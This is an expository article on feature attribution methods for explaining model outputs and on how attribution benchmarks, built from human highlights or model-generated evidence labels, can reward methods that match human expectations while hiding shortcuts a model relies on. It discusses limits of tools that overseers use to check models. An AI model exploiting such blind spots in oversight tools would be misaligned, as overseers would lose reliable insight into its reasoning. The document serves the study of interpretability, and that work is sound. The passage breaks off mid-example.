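# What counts as an important feature in attribution benchmarks, and what that means for oversight

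## Attribution scores and what they are checked against

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method takes a trained model, one input, and the output to be explained, such as the probability that a classifier gives to the label "positive". It returns a number, called an attribution score, for each part of the input. The parts are usually words in a text, pixels or patches in an image, or fields such as income in a loan application. A high score means that the part contributed a lot to the output.

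*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines this formally. For a model F and an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ), where aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x) relative to a baseline x′. The baseline is an input that stands for the absence of information, such as an all-black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. It is needed because how much a word contributed depends on what would have been there instead. A classifier has only one output to explain, but a language model produces a new output with every word it writes. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, showed that the same method then gives different scores for different versions of the attribution question.

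Here is an invented example, small enough to check by hand. A classifier of film reviews reads "beautiful acting and a moving story on Netflix", which is eight words, and gives a probability of 0.95 that the review is positive. Suppose that this probability is a plain sum:

0.95 = 0.30 (base) + 0.50 ("Netflix") + 0.10 ("beautiful") + 0.05 ("moving")

The other five words add nothing to the sum. Since the sum is the whole model, anyone can read the correct attribution scores directly from it. Real networks are not this simple, which is why attribution methods exist.

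### Four ways to compute a score

Gradient times input is the cheapest of the common methods. A text model represents each word as a vector xᵢ, and the gradient measures how fast the output f would move if that vector shifted slightly, so the score is

sᵢ = ∇ᵢf(x) · xᵢ

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input went to zero. The estimate fails where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises linearly from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so x gets a score of zero even though it is the function's only input.

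Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues proposed as the remedy, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the slope is 1 for half of the way from 0 to 2 and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5 and the distance is 2, so x gets a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

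Leave-one-out needs no gradients. It deletes one part of the input, runs the model again and records the difference:

sᵢ = f(x) − f(x without i)

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied the idea to sentiment classifiers, measuring how erasing a word changed the likelihood of the correct label. They found that scores can be negative. For example, erasing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" made the model better at recognising the review as very positive. *Jevidence* (2026) still includes the method among its comparison methods for finding which units of a document drove a decision. It requires one run per unit, plus one for the intact document.

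LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, deletes many random subsets of the words instead of one word at a time. It then fits a simple linear model g to the results, choosing the weights that minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

where z runs over the damaged copies and π(z) counts copies close to the original more heavily. The weights of g are the attribution scores, usually cut down to a handful of words that a person can take in. Ribeiro and colleagues were open about the weak point: if the model is far from linear even in the neighbourhood of this one input, a faithful explanation of this form may not exist.

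### Why the scores need checking

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) point out in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that most of these methods get the right answer on a model that only adds up its features. When features interact, the methods can disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function min(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), which gives an output of 1. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller number. The Shapley method, which averages a feature's effect over every order in which the features could be added, gives each feature one half. Leave-one-out would give each feature 1, because setting either to zero takes the output to zero, so the scores would add up to twice the output.

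The function in that example is fully known and only returns the smaller of two numbers, yet the methods disagree because each defines "contributed" differently. Sundararajan and colleagues themselves call a preference between the first two answers "somewhat subjective". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics, conclude that every attribution method depends on assumptions, and they ask researchers to report the baseline and other choices along with the scores.

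With real networks the disagreements are larger and harder to diagnose. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) compares four methods on one sentence from a collection of film reviews, using a sentiment classifier built on the language model BERT. The word "eastwood" ranked highest by gradient size, lowest by both gradient times input and LIME, and somewhere in the middle by Integrated Gradients. A developer who suspected that the classifier relied on names in the reviews could find evidence for or against that suspicion in this sentence, depending on the method used.

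That sentence is not unusual. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) compared six methods on a network that sorts news sentences by topic. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in exactly the same position. This is a strict measure, but even ignoring order, two closely related gradient methods shared only 61% of their top words. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements at work. In a follow-up study with practitioners, 86% of the answers about how to settle a disagreement were either a rule of thumb, such as sticking with a favourite method, or an admission of not knowing.

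Bilodeau and colleagues proved a limit on methods that satisfy completeness and a second property, linearity, under which a feature that does not interact with the others gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the best-known Shapley method, satisfy both. For model classes about as flexible as ordinary neural networks, no way of reading such scores can guarantee better than random guessing on whether the output is sensitive to small changes in a feature. Two models can have the same scores and behave quite differently near the input, partly because the scores also depend on what each model does far away, near the baseline. A score of zero therefore does not show that a feature has no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a clinical-trials paper that made this inference, treating eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero as having no effect on the trial's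 survival measure. The theorem is about the worst case, so a method can still do well on the models people actually train, but this has to be checked.

The obvious check is to see whether the highlighted words make sense. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed more than 300 papers from 2014 to 2020 that introduced an explanation method, and found that one in three offered only hand-picked examples of this kind as evidence. But when a method highlights a strange word, such as "Netflix" in the invented review, either the method is wrong about the classifier, or it is right and the classifier is bad. A sensible highlight is ambiguous too, because a bad method can highlight sensible words that a bad classifier doesn't rely on. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) lays out the four combinations of good or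 bad method and good or bad classifier, and finds that an observer who judges by appearance reaches the correct conclusion only when both are good.

To break the tie, a benchmark needs a reference, which is a set or ranking of features that it treats as truly important. Nobody can get this reference directly from the network, because the network's behaviour comes from millions of unlabelled numerical weights.

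### Plausibility and faithfulness

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two qualities of a good explanation, using terms that most of the field has since adopted. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other, and Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's real reasoning. If that explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge would have been better off with an obviously bad one.

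They also argue that people cannot grade faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Showing that explanations help users do their jobs better does not establish faithfulness either. In their thought experiment, a system highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent how the model reached its answer.

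Experiments can stand in for inspection. A model relies on a feature if changing that feature changes the output. Deleting "Netflix" from the invented review lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.45, so the classifier relies on "Netflix", whether or not people consider it a good reason. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) builds a formal definition of faithfulness on this idea. The definition uses a chosen family of changes, such as masking single words, and a chosen tolerance. An attribution is faithful, relative to those two choices, if its scores predict the effects of the changes to within the tolerance. The definition also requires validity, which for masking means that the model saw masked text during training.

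Even so, faithfulness is less settled than its definition suggests. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) showed that any two of three common tests can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this happens because "accurately reflects the model" leaves open which changes to the input matter and how to add up the results, not because some of the tests are simply mistaken. Those choices have to depend on the purpose of the explanation. A doctor wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, while a developer wants to find the feature behind an error. An American lender that turns down an applicant is legally required to state its actual principal reasons, not just plausible ones.

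### What an overseer wants

An overseer is a person or system that checks whether a model reaches its outputs for acceptable reasons. Much of the job is looking for shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more challenging conditions. One of its examples is a network that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In work on attribution, "shortcut" often means a feature, such as the token, that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection to the task. Such a feature is also called a "spurious feature".

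Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to find a shortcut in a text classifier. The classifier sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of unseen messages. LIME's top words for one message included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A person asked to underline the evidence for atheism in a message would not have underlined "Posting".

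Calling a feature a shortcut means judging that the model relies on it and that it shouldn't. Experiments can establish the reliance, but whether it is wrong is a judgement about the task, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". An overseer can make that judgement but needs the attribution to show what the model relies on. An attribution method that tends to return the words people already consider proper evidence mixes the two questions, and it will be least informative when the model relies on something it shouldn't, which is what the overseer is there to catch. An overseer therefore wants attributions to be faithful to the model first, especially when the faithful answer looks wrong.

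### Four kinds of reference

Suppose two attribution methods are applied to the Netflix review. People who mark the words that make the review positive choose "beautiful" and "moving". Method A highlights the same two words, while Method B ranks "Netflix" first and "beautiful" second. The classifier is a sum that anyone can read, so we know what it relies on and can work out how each kind of benchmark would score A and B. Designers of real benchmarks have no such sum, so they need something else to check attribution scores against.

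Benchmarks check attribution scores against four kinds of reference. The first is human highlights, the words that people mark as evidence for a label, as in ERASER, a 2020 benchmark for text models. The second is deletion, in which words are removed or masked, and those whose removal changes the output most count as important. The third is the model rationale, a selection of words or a written reason that a model produces to justify its answer. The fourth is the planted feature, which researchers insert into the data so that they know the model relies on it. Bastings and colleagues, for example, inserted made-up tokens that determine the label.

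## Human highlights and the people who make them

To build a benchmark from human highlights, researchers take texts with known labels and ask people, called annotators, to mark the evidence for each label. An attribution method scores well if the words it ranks highest are the ones the annotators marked.

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) puts seven datasets of this kind into one format. Lengths below are in tokens, the words or pieces of words that a model processes.

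| Dataset | What the label says | Examples | Average length | Share of text marked | Agreement (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | whether a review is positive or negative | 2,000 | 774 | 9% | 0.71 |
| CoS-E | the right answer to a common-sense question | 10,900 | 28 | 27% | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 569,000 | 16 | 27% | 0.74 |
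| FEVER | whether a text supports or refutes a claim | 110,000 | 327 | 20% | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | whether a proposed answer to a reading question is true | 32,000 | 303 | 17% | 0.73 |
| BoolQ | yes or no to a question about a Wikipedia article | 10,700 | 3,583 | 7% | 0.62 |
| Evidence Inference | whether a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 9,900 | 4,761 | 1% | none |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two sets of marks agree beyond chance:

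κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of words on which the two sets agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

These kappas look good partly because of how DeYoung and colleagues measured them. For Movie Reviews, BoolQ and e-SNLI, they compared each annotator with the majority vote, which includes that annotator's own vote. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of the research team marked 24 to 100 documents themselves and compared their marks with the existing ones. Evidence Inference has no kappa because only one medical professional marked each article.

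The share of text that annotators highlight depends a lot on whether they have to find all the evidence or just enough of it. The original highlights cover about 7% of the text in the Movie Reviews validation set. When DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive highlights for a sample of reviews, the share rose to 19%. In Evidence Inference, it rose from 1.4% to 4.5%. A method scored against the original highlights loses points for finding real evidence that the annotator skipped.

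### Recruiting annotators

DeYoung and colleagues hired two fluent English speakers at $8.50 an hour to mark the film reviews exhaustively. For Evidence Inference they hired four medical professionals, who spent about half an hour on each article. For BoolQ they used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid $1.50 for a task that took 21 minutes on average. They say they did not intend the pay to be so low.

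The quality of human highlights depends on careful recruitment. In *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP*, Chiang and Lee (2022) asked Mechanical Turk workers to mark words in 100 CoS-E questions and 100 sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts. Employers on the site can filter workers by approval rate, the share of their past work that earlier employers accepted. The instructions warned that Chiang and Lee would reject any submission with no marked words. Even so, among workers with approval rates above 80%, about 17% of the CoS-E submissions were blank. Above 95%, only about 1.7% of workers sent in blanks, but bad marks turned up at every approval level. Some workers marked only the first word of each text, and others marked what looked like random punctuation and words such as "the". The site's "Master" qualification did not screen these workers out either,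 so Chiang and Lee ran ten trial tasks and picked reliable workers by hand.

Anyone using a published set of highlights would want to know whether its makers did something similar. Chiang and Lee checked the seven ERASER datasets and found that none documented both the annotators' qualifications and the detailed instructions they received.

### Giving annotators the label, or asking for it

In most of these datasets, annotators are given the correct label and asked only for the evidence. In CoS-E, for example, annotators see a question and its correct answer, then highlight the words in the question that justify the answer. Some datasets also restrict where the evidence can be. In e-SNLI, when the two sentences neither agreed nor conflicted, annotators could highlight words only in the second sentence. If a model relied on something in the first sentence to classify such a pair, an accurate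 attribution would count as a mistake.

Giving annotators the label means they all mark evidence for the same answer, but some have to justify an answer they would not have given. Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, let annotators choose the label first and then mark the evidence for it. One of their reasons was that people are bad at explaining other people's decisions. The drawback is that annotators then disagree about labels, and it makes little sense to compare one person's evidence for "positive" with another's evidence for "negative".

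Human highlights are hard to compare with attribution scores when the model makes a mistake. If a classifier calls a positive review negative, the annotators' highlights support "positive", while the attribution scores explain the model's prediction of "negative".

### Wording the instructions

Annotators are usually told to "mark the words that support the label", or something similar. Chiang and Lee compared four vague wordings of this instruction, such as "support" and "critical for predicting", and two more versions with example annotations. They also tried a more precise instruction to mark a word if removing it would lower the annotator's confidence in the label.

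This last wording produced the shortest highlights. The hand-picked workers marked 21% of the words in the film reviews, compared with 29% to 45% under the other six sets of instructions. On CoS-E the figures were 20% and 30% to 43%. On the film reviews, annotators also agreed most under the removal wording, and showing them examples did not improve agreement. Most of these patterns in agreement did not appear on CoS-E. Chiang and Lee suggest this is because the CoS-E questions are shorter and people share common sense more than taste in films.

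The wording can decide which attribution method scores highest. Chiang and Lee applied five methods to a single BERT-based sentiment classifier and measured how well each method's top words agreed with the marks, again using kappa. Against the removal marks, Integrated Gradients came first with 0.47, and plain gradient size got 0.42. Against marks from workers who had seen examples of long, continuous highlights, Integrated Gradients fell to 0.34 and plain gradient size got 0.41.

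Leave-one-out scored only 0.34 against the words annotators marked under the removal wording, well below the gradient methods, even though that wording seems to be the human version of leave-one-out. One obvious difference is that the annotators were predicting their own confidence, while leave-one-out measures the classifier's.

The wording also causes problems when a text contains the same kind of evidence twice. Deleting either "beautiful" or "moving" from the invented review, "beautiful acting and a moving story on Netflix", still leaves the other word. Someone who followed the instruction literally might decide that no single deletion would make them less confident, and so mark nothing. Chiang and Lee's workers, however, had to mark at least one word.

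### Merging the marks

When several people mark the same text, a benchmark usually needs to combine their marks into one reference. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares several ways of doing this. Suppose three people mark the Netflix review. All three mark "beautiful", two mark "moving" and one marks "acting". A majority vote keeps "beautiful" and "moving". A union keeps every word anyone marked, so it also includes "acting". A soft reference scores each word by the share of annotators who marked it, so "beautiful" gets 1, "moving" gets 0.67 and "acting" gets 0.33.

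Majority voting is the standard way to combine annotators' highlights, but it can discard one annotator's entire reason for a label. Muscato and colleagues give an example from HateXplain, a dataset of posts from the social networks Twitter and Gab. Two annotators labelled a post about immigration as hate speech, and a third labelled it as merely offensive. Only the third marked the word "idiot", so the majority reference leaves it out, even though the word was presumably a large part of why the post seemed offensive.

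### Turning marks into a score

Let S be the set of words that a method selects and H the set that people marked. Token F1 combines precision, the share of selected words that people marked, with recall, the share of marked words that the method selected:

P = |S ∩ H| / |S|

R = |S ∩ H| / |H|

token F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Intersection-over-union, or IOU, divides the overlap by everything that either side picked:

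IOU = |S ∩ H| / |S ∪ H|

DeYoung and colleagues count a selected passage as a hit if its intersection over union (IOU) with a marked passage is above 0.5, and compute an F1 score from the hits. Jakobsen and colleagues use a simpler version, in which each text scores 1 if its IOU is at least 0.5 and 0 otherwise.

Both measures need a definite set of words, while an attribution method returns a ranking. Jakobsen and colleagues, like Chiang and Lee, cut the ranking off at about the number of words that people mark on average. The third measure, AUPRC, avoids the cut-off. It is the area under the curve that plots precision against recall as the selection grows one word at a time. A common way to compute it is

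AUPRC = Σₖ (Rₖ − Rₖ₋₁) · Pₖ

where Pₖ and Rₖ are the precision and recall of the top k words.

In the Netflix example, people mark "beautiful" and "moving", so each method picks two words. Method A picks the same two and has a token F1 of 1.0. Method B picks "Netflix" and "beautiful". Half of its words are right and it finds half of the marked words, so its token F1 is 0.5. The two sets share one word out of three, and an IOU of 1/3 is a miss at the 0.5 threshold. If B ranks "moving" third, its AUPRC is ½ · ½ + ½ · ⅔, or about 0.58. B scores lower than A on every measure, even though the classifier in this example is a known sum and B ranks its top three words in the right order.

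B's score also depends on the instructions. If the annotator marks only "beautiful", the cut-off drops to one word, B selects just "Netflix", and its token F1 is 0. An annotator who prefers longer phrases might mark "beautiful", "acting" and "moving". B then selects three words, two of which match the annotator's, and its token F1 is 0.67. Its IOU is exactly 0.5, which Jakobsen and colleagues count as a hit but DeYoung and colleagues count as a miss.

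Even the names of the measures are not entirely consistent. Muscato and colleagues define IOU F1 as 2 · IOU / (1 + IOU), which is algebraically the same as token F1. For B, both equal 0.5. But their results report different numbers for the two measures, so they presumably used a threshold that their definition omits.

These scores mean little without a baseline. In ERASER's trials on Movie Reviews, LIME had an AUPRC of 0.280, and scores assigned at random had 0.259. On CoS-E, random scores had an AUPRC of 0.594, higher than both gradients (0.585) and LIME (0.544). DeYoung and colleagues do not claim to have found the best measures, and ERASER also includes deletion tests, which do not compare a method's choices with human marks.

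### Whose marks are they?

Jakobsen and colleagues asked whether attributions match some people's marks better than others'. They recruited 929 people through Prolific, a website for research participants, in six groups: Black, Latino and White people, each split into those under 36 and those over 37. They dropped people who failed an attention check or whose survey answers did not match their group. Most of the mismatches were in ethnicity. For instance, many people whom Prolific listed as Latino described themselves as White. Jakobsen and colleagues point out that this need not be an error, since people often identify with more than one ethnicity. The exclusions left 744 annotators and 7,458 annotations.

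Each person labelled and marked about ten items from one of three datasets: SST-2, CoS-E, or DynaSent, which contains sentences from reviews of products and services. For CoS-E, Jakobsen and colleagues used Chiang and Lee's removal wording. One person from each group annotated each item. To keep the comparison fair, they compared marks only on items where all six annotators had chosen the same label, which left 209 of the 480 DynaSent items, 152 of the 263 from SST-2 and 161 of the 500 from CoS-E. This excluded more than half of the items, and those that remained were probably the easier ones.

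The marks differed between groups even on these items. In the two sentiment datasets, young Black annotators' marks overlapped least with everyone else's.

Jakobsen and colleagues then trained 16 classifiers, from model families such as BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, and compared their attributions with each group's marks. They used two attribution methods. Attention rollout follows the attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others, through all the network's layers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the output backwards, layer by layer, until each word has a share.

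With LRP, the average token F1 over the 16 models was 0.29. For each model, Jakobsen and colleagues also calculated the gap between the groups it matched best and worst, which averaged 0.054. In the sentiment datasets, models matched older annotators better than younger ones within each ethnic group, except on SST-2, where they matched younger White annotators better than older ones. CoS-E showed no large differences between groups.

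They conclude that models align best with older and White annotators, but 0.29 is a very low score. People marked about 30% of the words, and the cut-off selected about the same share for the models. If a method picked 30% of the words at random, about 30% of its picks would be marked words, and it would find about 30% of all the marked words, for a token F1 of roughly 0.3. On average, then, LRP's top words matched human marks about as well as random words would.

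This suggests a duller explanation for the age pattern. At chance level, a group that marks more words gets a higher token F1, simply because its marks are easier to hit. Jakobsen and colleagues report how much each group marked, as a percentage of the text:

| Group | DynaSent | SST-2 | CoS-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, older | 33.7 | 32.1 | 31.9 |
| Black, younger | 32.5 | 25.1 | 32.9 |
| Latino, older | 31.5 | 30.7 | 34.1 |
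| Latino, younger | 29.8 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
| White, older | 34.7 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| White, younger | 29.1 | 32.7 | 33.6 |

In the sentiment datasets, older annotators marked more than younger ones in every ethnic group except White annotators on SST-2, which is also the only exception in the results. On CoS-E, where the models showed no large group differences, all six groups marked similar amounts. The highest and lowest percentages differ by 5.6 points on DynaSent, 7.6 on SST-2 and 2.2 on CoS-E. These differences average about 0.051 on the token F1 scale, compared with the reported gap of 0.054.

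The percentages cover all the items, including those without full agreement on the label, so the match could be partly luck. The match also doesn't explain everything. On DynaSent, for example, young Black annotators marked slightly more than average, but their marks were still distinct from the others'. The disagreement between people seems real, but the evidence that models favour some of them is much weaker.

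Larger models mostly matched human marks worse than smaller ones did, although they generally did better at the tasks. Jakobsen and colleagues had expected them to match better. Under attention rollout, token F1 fell significantly with model size on all three datasets. Under LRP, it fell significantly only on DynaSent and rose significantly on CoS-E. The gap between groups did not depend on size. All 16 models are classifiers from the BERT era that do not generate text, so the trend is weak evidence about the language models of 2026.

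### Keeping every annotator's marks

More recent work tries to preserve annotators' disagreement instead of resolving it by majority vote, although it still uses BERT-era models. Muscato and colleagues used about 20,000 HateXplain posts, each marked by three annotators, and HateBRXplain, which contains 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians, marked by two experts. On HateXplain, the average IOU between annotators was 0.35. If a benchmark scored one annotator's marks against another's, as it does for an attribution method, the annotator would often miss the 0.5 threshold. The two experts on HateBRXplain overlapped more, with an IOU of 0.67.

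Muscato and colleagues trained classifiers to attend to words that people had marked, using majority, union or soft versions of the marks as the target. They conclude that softer versions generally work better, but their results are mixed. On HateXplain, one classifier's AUPRC rose from 0.753 with majority marks to 0.798 with soft ones. On HateBRXplain, the same change lowered token F1 from 0.745 to 0.655. The best IOU F1 on HateXplain, 0.557, came from a classifier whose target was randomly sampled words, so it is hard to attribute the gains to a fuller representation of what annotators think.

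They also asked five people to rate explanations for 40 posts, who disagreed as well. For a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, their ratings of how sensible the highlighted words were ranged from 1 to 4 on a five-point scale.

*Fine-Grained Perspectives* (Sarumi, Welch and Braun, 2026) models each annotator separately. It uses 488 sentence pairs, for which four annotators explained their labels in a sentence instead of highlighting words. The system learns a numerical profile of each annotator, predicts which label that person would choose, and writes a reason for it. The better of two versions averaged 53 out of 100 on a measure of how close its reasons were in meaning to the annotators' own. Three of the annotators were Chinese master's students and the fourth was a German postdoc, so the study can't separate the effects of nationality, education and personality.

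The dataset's annotators wrote reasons for their labels, then judged whether each reason, including their own, really supported its label. Agreement rose substantially once these judgements were taken into account, so part of what had looked like a difference of perspective was error.

A soft reference keeps every annotator's marks, including those of the one who objected to "idiot". It lets researchers see how well one person's marks predict another's, which is a more realistic target than a perfect score. But it gives careless marks the same weight as careful ones, so it still needs the kind of screening that Chiang and Lee did by hand.

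The bigger problem for an overseer is that adding annotators doesn't help with a word that none of them would mark. If nobody marks "Netflix", its value is zero in the majority, union and soft references, whether three people read the review or 744, and method A still beats method B. Keeping all the marks describes human disagreement better, but it still only records what people count as evidence, when the overseer is asking about the classifier.

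### Evidence labels that a model produces

Human marks are also slow and expensive to collect. De Grandis, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026), in *DocAttriBench*, a benchmark from September 2026, had a model produce the evidence labels instead. The task is to answer a question about an image of a page and point to the part of the page that supports the answer. Software first divides the page into elements such as paragraphs, tables and pictures. A model that reads both images and text, Qwen2.5-VL, then computes the perplexity of the known answer, which is low when the model finds the answer likely:

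ρ(I) = exp(−(1/N) Σ log P(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, I))

Here I is the page image and t₁ to t_N are the tokens of the answer. The method masks one element Q at a time and records how much the logarithm of the perplexity rises:

Δ(Q) = log ρ(I without Q) − log ρ(I)

This is leave-one-out applied to parts of a page. The element with the highest score becomes the evidence label. De Grandis and colleagues discard an example if its top score is below 0.1 or less than 0.1 above the second-highest. For sources that already had evidence labels, they score the existing label and keep the example if the score is high enough. The resulting dataset covers 237,418 documents and 295,554 questions, which would be expensive to label by hand.

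Three annotators checked the labels by looking for the evidence themselves in 100 random examples from each source. The 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL matched a human choice in 58% to 91% of examples, depending on the source. After filtering, the range rose to 88% to 97%. Some source datasets contain answers that the page does not support, and when De Grandis and colleagues counted all of those as errors, the range was 78% to 92%. They built the benchmark with the 7-billion-parameter version because the larger one was not consistently better.

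For comparison, they inspected 100 examples from Paper-VISA, an earlier dataset that also used a model to write its questions and answers, and found errors in 33 of them. The filtering helps, but partly by removing hard cases, such as answers that appear in several places on the page. The method also assumes that all the evidence for an answer is in one element.

A second, automated check masked the chosen element in 1,600 examples. Masking made the answer less likely in 98.8% of cases for Qwen2.5-VL, which is unsurprising because that model had helped to choose the elements. InternVL2.5 is a better test, and its figure was 88.9%. Masking a random region of the same size had about a quarter of the effect on both models.

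These labels start from what affects a model's output, but the human check favours those that look plausible to people. This may make them less useful to an overseer. Suppose Qwen2.5-VL got an answer from a logo in the corner of the page instead of the paragraph that states it. Masking would correctly identify the logo, but the annotators would record a labelling error. Some mismatches in the unfiltered data could be like this, and the accuracy figures do not separate them from ordinary mistakes.

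## What agreement with people shows about a model

Attribution scores may disagree with human highlights because of the method or because of the model, as with "Netflix" in the invented review. An average agreement score does not separate these two causes.

Some arithmetic makes the problem concrete. Let p be the share of inputs on which the model relies on the marked words, and q the share on which the method correctly reports what the model relied on. Assume that q is the same whatever the model relies on, and that the method's mistakes never land on marked words by luck. Then

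agreement = p × q

An agreement of 0.72 could come from a perfect method applied to a model that uses something unexpected on 28% of inputs. It could also come from a model that always uses the marked words and a method that is wrong 28% of the time. A developer should repair the model in the first case and replace the method in the second.

A single mismatch is just as hard to interpret. Suppose p is 0.9 and q is 0.8, which again gives 0.72. Out of 100 inputs, 28 produce a mismatch. In 18 of these, the model relied on the marked words and the method was wrong. In 8, the model used a shortcut and the method found it. In the other 2, the model used a shortcut but the method reported something else. An overseer who investigated every mismatch would find that the method had identified a real shortcut in less than a third of them.

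In *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, Wang and Wang (2022) built a case in which an explanation that is certainly right still fails a test. They used a linear classifier of handwritten digits, where each pixel's contribution can be read from its weight. They tested it with the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scored pixel falls inside a box around the digit, and it passed on 100% of images. They then changed the top-left corner pixel's weights so that it contributed most to every digit's score. All ten scores rose equally, so accuracy stayed at 79.51%, but the Pointing Game result fell to 0%.

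This example is slightly odd because a pixel that raises every digit's score equally never affects which digit wins. An attribution for the difference between two digits' scores would give the corner pixel zero. The experiment shows that an exact explanation can fail the Pointing Game completely, but the corner pixel was not a shortcut that drove any decisions.

In their other demonstration, Wang and Wang altered photographs, by amounts too small for people to see, until an untrained image network gave the right labels. The network classified 99.96% of the altered photographs correctly, while a trained version classified 72.2% of the originals correctly. Heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a popular attribution method for images, picked out the objects well for the trained network and badly for the untrained one. There is little reason to expect a network with random weights to rely on the objects, so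 judging Grad-CAM by how well its heatmaps match them could wrongly blame the method.

### How agreement selects against finding shortcuts

Benchmarks help people choose between methods, and choosing by agreement with people favours methods that hide shortcuts. Suppose a model relies on human-marked words in 90 of 100 inputs and on a shortcut in the other 10. A perfectly faithful method returns the shortcut for those 10, so it scores 0.90. A method that always copies the human marks scores 1.00 but never reveals the shortcut.

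Few real methods are perfect or pure copies, so the table adds two imperfect ones, C and D.

| Method | Correct on the 90 ordinary inputs | Correct on the 10 shortcut inputs | Total correct | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly faithful | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0.90 |
| Copies human marks | 90 | 0 | 90 | 1.00 |
| C | 85 | 10 | 95 | 0.85 |
| D | 81 | 0 | 81 | 0.91 |

C is better than D on both kinds of input, but D scores higher. On the 10 shortcut inputs, D returns the words that people marked, and the benchmark counts these mistakes as successes.

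The example assumes that each input is a plain hit or miss, and that C's and D's mistakes on ordinary inputs never match the marks. It also assumes that on the shortcut inputs the model uses only the shortcut, which no annotator marks. In practice a model may use a shortcut alongside proper evidence. If shortcuts affect a share s of inputs, and the model's real reasons on those inputs overlap with the human marks by a fraction o, a perfectly faithful method scores

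1 − s(1 − o)

In the invented film review, the classifier relied on both "Netflix" and "beautiful", and the method that reported both words had a token F1 of 0.5. With o = 0.5 and s = 0.1, the faithful method scores 0.95 instead of 0.90. If annotators recognise and mark the shortcut, o is 1 and the penalty disappears.

The penalty also shrinks when shortcuts are rare. If the model uses one on a single input in 100, the faithful method scores 0.99. Noise can easily hide a gap of 0.01, so the benchmark is then almost no help in judging whether a method can find the rare case that an overseer may care about most.

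Agreement is more useful for ruling out very bad methods. If one method is correct on 40 of the 90 ordinary inputs and another on 80, the second will score higher however they treat the shortcuts, since the first can gain at most 10 points from hiding them. Many real methods may be as inaccurate as the first. In ERASER's trials on film reviews, LIME barely beat random scores.

The effect also depends on how a method could come to resemble human highlights. Integrated Gradients is a fixed formula that is not trained on highlights, so the pressure to resemble them can only come from researchers, who decide which formulas to keep and how to tune them. The pressure is much stronger when a developer trains the explanation system on the highlights.

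### The case against plausibility as a target

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes a system with two parts. A selector, trained to imitate human highlights, picks out a few words, and a predictor chooses the label from those words alone. The system receives this review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short."

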